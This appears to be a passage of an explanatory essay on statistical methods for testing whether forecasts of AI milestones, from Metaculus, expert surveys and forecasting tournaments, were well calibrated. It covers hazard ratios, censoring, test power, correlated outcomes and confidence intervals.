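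One unresolved question in the top band perhaps should have resolved, according to comments on Metaculus. Counting it would raise the number of events to eight and could lower the expected number to 5.3. Correct forecasts would produce eight or more events about 17 percent of the time, so even then the count would not be strong evidence that events came earlier than forecast.

With seven events, the test can reliably detect only errors of about threefold or more. Detecting a 1.5-fold error takes about 48 events, so this set of 41 questions would be too small even if every event had happened.

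Overdue questions were another weakness in the data. The person who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions on Metaculus told the reviewer that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened. If an event has happened but its question still counts as unresolved, forecasts look too early. The reviewer also used the forecast as it stood a quarter of the way from a question's opening to its closing. If a question closes when its event happens, the time of that forecast depends on the event date, so U is no longer uniform even for a perfect forecaster.

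### Later evidence about dates

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) checked the first 5.5 years of those forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Levermore counted 10 tasks that had become feasible, compared with about 9 that the experts had expected.

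We can also estimate r from Levermore's rough probabilities for the 32 milestones. Multiplying a hazard by r changes a probability p to 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, and the expected number of events reaches 10 when r is about 1.1. The 95 percent interval for r is about 0.5 to 2.2, so the experts may have been right, but events could also have been happening at half or twice the forecast rate.

Levermore had to judge whether AI had met each milestone's description, which added as much uncertainty as the sampling did. Levermore's 90 percent interval for the number met was 7 to 15. The best estimate of r falls to 0.67 if the number was 7 and rises to 2.2 if it was 15.

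In a version of the review on the AI Impacts website, Levermore also calculates how the experts would have scored with different dates. Their actual forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.26 if they had forecast every milestone to take 1.5 times as long and 0.29 if they had shortened their forecasts by the same factor. Levermore sees this as a slight reason to doubt timelines more than 1.5 times longer or shorter than the experts'. But the interval for r is too wide to rule out errors of that size, and the scores are sensitive to Levermore's method, which generally rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had given. A small change in dates could therefore turn a 50 percent forecast into a 10 percent one.

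Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the experts' forecasts for the same 32 milestones "just right", but a second assessment of the same events doesn't increase the sample size.

Several events in 2025 and 2026 came earlier than forecasters expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares this with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, had given it a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. Because the question asked for a year, these probabilities are in effect the transformed dates, 0.023 and 0.086.

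AI exceeded expectations by even more in mathematical research. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. U would be about 0.04 with either date, assuming a constant hazard.

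The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) is about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It resolved with a date of 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community date shown beside the result, 28 November 2025. A calibration check needs a forecast from a fixed time, such as the spot scoring time of 15 September 2022, rather than the forecast that stood when the event happened.

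People discuss these three cases partly because they were surprising, so an evaluator cannot simply include them in a test. If 30 independent forecasts were all correct and every date were known, the lowest U would be 0.023 or less about half the time. The evaluator needs the other date questions from the same tournament, including those still unresolved, to judge whether 0.023 is surprising.

A question's exact wording affects which results resolve it. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also concerns the mathematical olympiad, but the July 2025 result did not resolve it because the question requires an open-source AI. An evaluator who treated "AI wins olympiad gold" as the event would record a resolution date for a question that was still open.

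The questions that attract the most attention will resolve slowly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that they would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a 25 percent chance that it would be by 2039, which together imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Such a forecast is nearly impossible to test in the next few years, because even if it is accurate, the event will probably not happen in that time.

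The same panel forecast earlier dates for an AI model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. This question may well resolve soon, but it will provide only one event for checking each group's calibration.

### Scores and yes-or-no questions are separate evidence

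Most of the newer reviews score numeric or yes-or-no questions instead of dates. In a numeric question, forecasters predict a value on a scheduled day, such as the best benchmark score at the end of 2026. Everyone learns the answer that day, so there is no censoring. But if the score is 20 points above the forecast median, that error does not imply that a hazard was wrong by any particular factor.

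The accuracy of numeric AI forecasts has varied by year and subject. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 predicted that the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, would rise from 44 to 57.1 percent, but it reached 67.5. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports much better forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the score was 40.7. The same forecasters predicted 88 percent on one coding benchmark, where the result was 80.9, and underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by nearly half.

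Forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress by even more. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts on the same panel. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, while forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment were accurate.

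Errors on different subjects can also cancel out when the questions are pooled. In a Metaculus tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. The pooled transformed values for those 69 questions were uniform, even though forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications.

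*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities it forecast advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent. Their multiplier resembles r but comes from measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, whose pace can be measured before any milestone is reached. The scenario also gives one path, not a probability distribution, so its calibration can't be tested.

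Yes-or-no questions are closer to date forecasts, because the probability of an event by a deadline is one point on F. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten such forecasts, made in mid-January, of events happening by the end of the year. Five had a probability of about 80 percent and five about 20 percent. By 13 August, three of the ten events had happened or probably had, and two more were ambiguous. If each event's hazard was constant, the forecasts implied about 3.7 events by then.

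The forecaster nevertheless concludes that AI is reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. This conclusion is based partly on how close AI seems to completing the remaining tasks, which a yes-or-no count leaves out. The count alone cannot establish the conclusion, because detecting an r of 1.5 takes about 48 events and an r of 1.3 about 114. A flurry of mathematical results prompted this early evaluation, so its timing also favoured finding fast progress.

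### Questions that share causes

The calculations so far treat events as independent, but AI milestones often depend on the same models, chips and research methods. Todd attributes several forecasting errors to one cause, doubt in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. That pace continued, and forecasts were wrong in both mathematics and programming.

If n results each have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

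n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For the 41 Metaculus questions, a correlation of 0.2 gives 41/9, or about 4.6.

| Correlation between each pair | Independent questions that 41 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 13.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The value 0.2 is an illustration, since seven events are too few to estimate the correlation well. It is probably too high for questions with a very small V, whose outcomes depend mostly on chance even if the pace of progress is shared. The formula also limits how much adding questions can help. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million questions would give no more information than five independent ones.

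Small correlations between outcomes can change a conclusion about calibration. The 2021 review also covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether an AI development would happen by a deadline. The community's probabilities implied 17.5 developments, but 11 happened. The reviewer put the chance of a count that low at 2.5 percent if the questions were independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes, the chance would be roughly 13 percent.

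Counting forecasts instead of events exaggerates the sample even more. Epoch AI's review draws on 421 forecasters, but they all answered the same 11 questions. Having more forecasters makes the median forecast more stable but doesn't add outcomes to test it against. In 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive, with a median of September 2027. All of those forecasts can be tested against only one outcome, the date the system arrives.

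AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists 123 forecasts from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold. Fourteen of them give the chance that AGI arrives before different years between 2028 and 2046. One arrival date would settle all fourteen, so they are points on a single curve. They are slightly inconsistent, because the chance is 80 percent before 2039 but 78 percent before 2040, and a cumulative probability cannot fall.

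### How one fast year affects correct forecasts

Suppose one year in four is a fast year for AI. Each milestone has a 40 percent chance of happening in a fast year and a 13.3 percent chance in any other year. A forecaster who does not know which kind of year is coming should give each milestone a 20 percent chance. These forecasts are correct, and each U is uniform.

An evaluator checks 40 such questions after one year, when the forecasts imply 8 events. The evaluator assumes the events are independent, in which case 13 or more should happen about 4 percent of the time, and rejects the forecasts as too late if the count reaches 13. But fast years average 16 events, and about 87 percent of them reach 13. The evaluator therefore rejects correct forecasts about 22 percent of the time. With exactly 16 events, the evaluator would report a p-value of 0.003.

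More questions would make this worse. With 400 questions, a fast year would produce about 160 events instead of the expected 80, and the test would reject the forecasts in almost every fast year. The evaluator would have strong evidence that the year was fast, but almost none about whether the forecaster had given fast years the right probability.

Questions that opened in different years can still be affected by the same fast period if much of their observation time falls within it. The evaluator can check each calendar year separately, counting only each question's hazard and any event within that year. If the ratio of observed to expected events is high in one year and near 1 in the others, a temporary surge is a plausible explanation. High ratios several years in a row point more towards a lasting error in the forecasts, although the years may be correlated.

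### Reporting a result that does not reject

A test with little power passes good and bad forecasts at similar rates. With seven independent events, the approximation above implies that correct forecasts pass 95 percent of the time and forecasts with an r of 1.5 pass 81 percent. If these two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the forecasts are correct only from 50 to 54 percent. If the alternative is instead forecasts with an r of 2, which pass 55 percent of the time, the probability rises to 63 percent.

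An interval for r shows whether a pass is weak or strong. If the forecasts implied seven events and seven happened, the estimate of r is 1, with an exact Poisson interval of 0.40 to 2.06. With 100 implied and 100 observed, the estimate is still 1, but the interval narrows to 0.81 to 1.22. Both sets pass with p-values near 1, but only the larger one rules out a 1.5-fold error.

The interval also gives a standard for claiming good calibration. To say that the hazards are right to within a factor of 1.5, an evaluator needs the whole interval to lie between 0.67 and 1.5. That takes about 24 events if the observed ratio is exactly 1, and more in the usual case where it isn't. This claim concerns only the overall pace.

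The interval is wider when events are correlated because shared surges and lulls change the pace of AI progress. If these add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ln r over an evaluation period, the variance of the estimate is about 1/D + 0.25. With seven events and a ratio of 1, the interval then runs from 0.29 to 3.4. Even an unlimited number of events in the same period would leave an interval of about 0.38 to 2.7. The 0.5 is an assumption, so an evaluator should show the interval under more than one value.

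A useful report of a small evaluation would therefore give the evaluation date, the number of questions still unresolved, the numbers of events observed and expected, and the interval for r, including the correlation assumed in calculating it. For the 41 Metaculus questions, it would report that seven events happened, the forecasts implied at least 6.7 events on the log-rank scale, and the published bands are too wide to give a single interval.

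Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numeric. It simulated outcomes for the yes-or-no questions as if its community's probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a worse Brier score than the actual 0.207. Metaculus concluded that it had too little data to reject perfect calibration, but added that the analysis "in no way suggests that the Community Prediction is perfectly calibrated".
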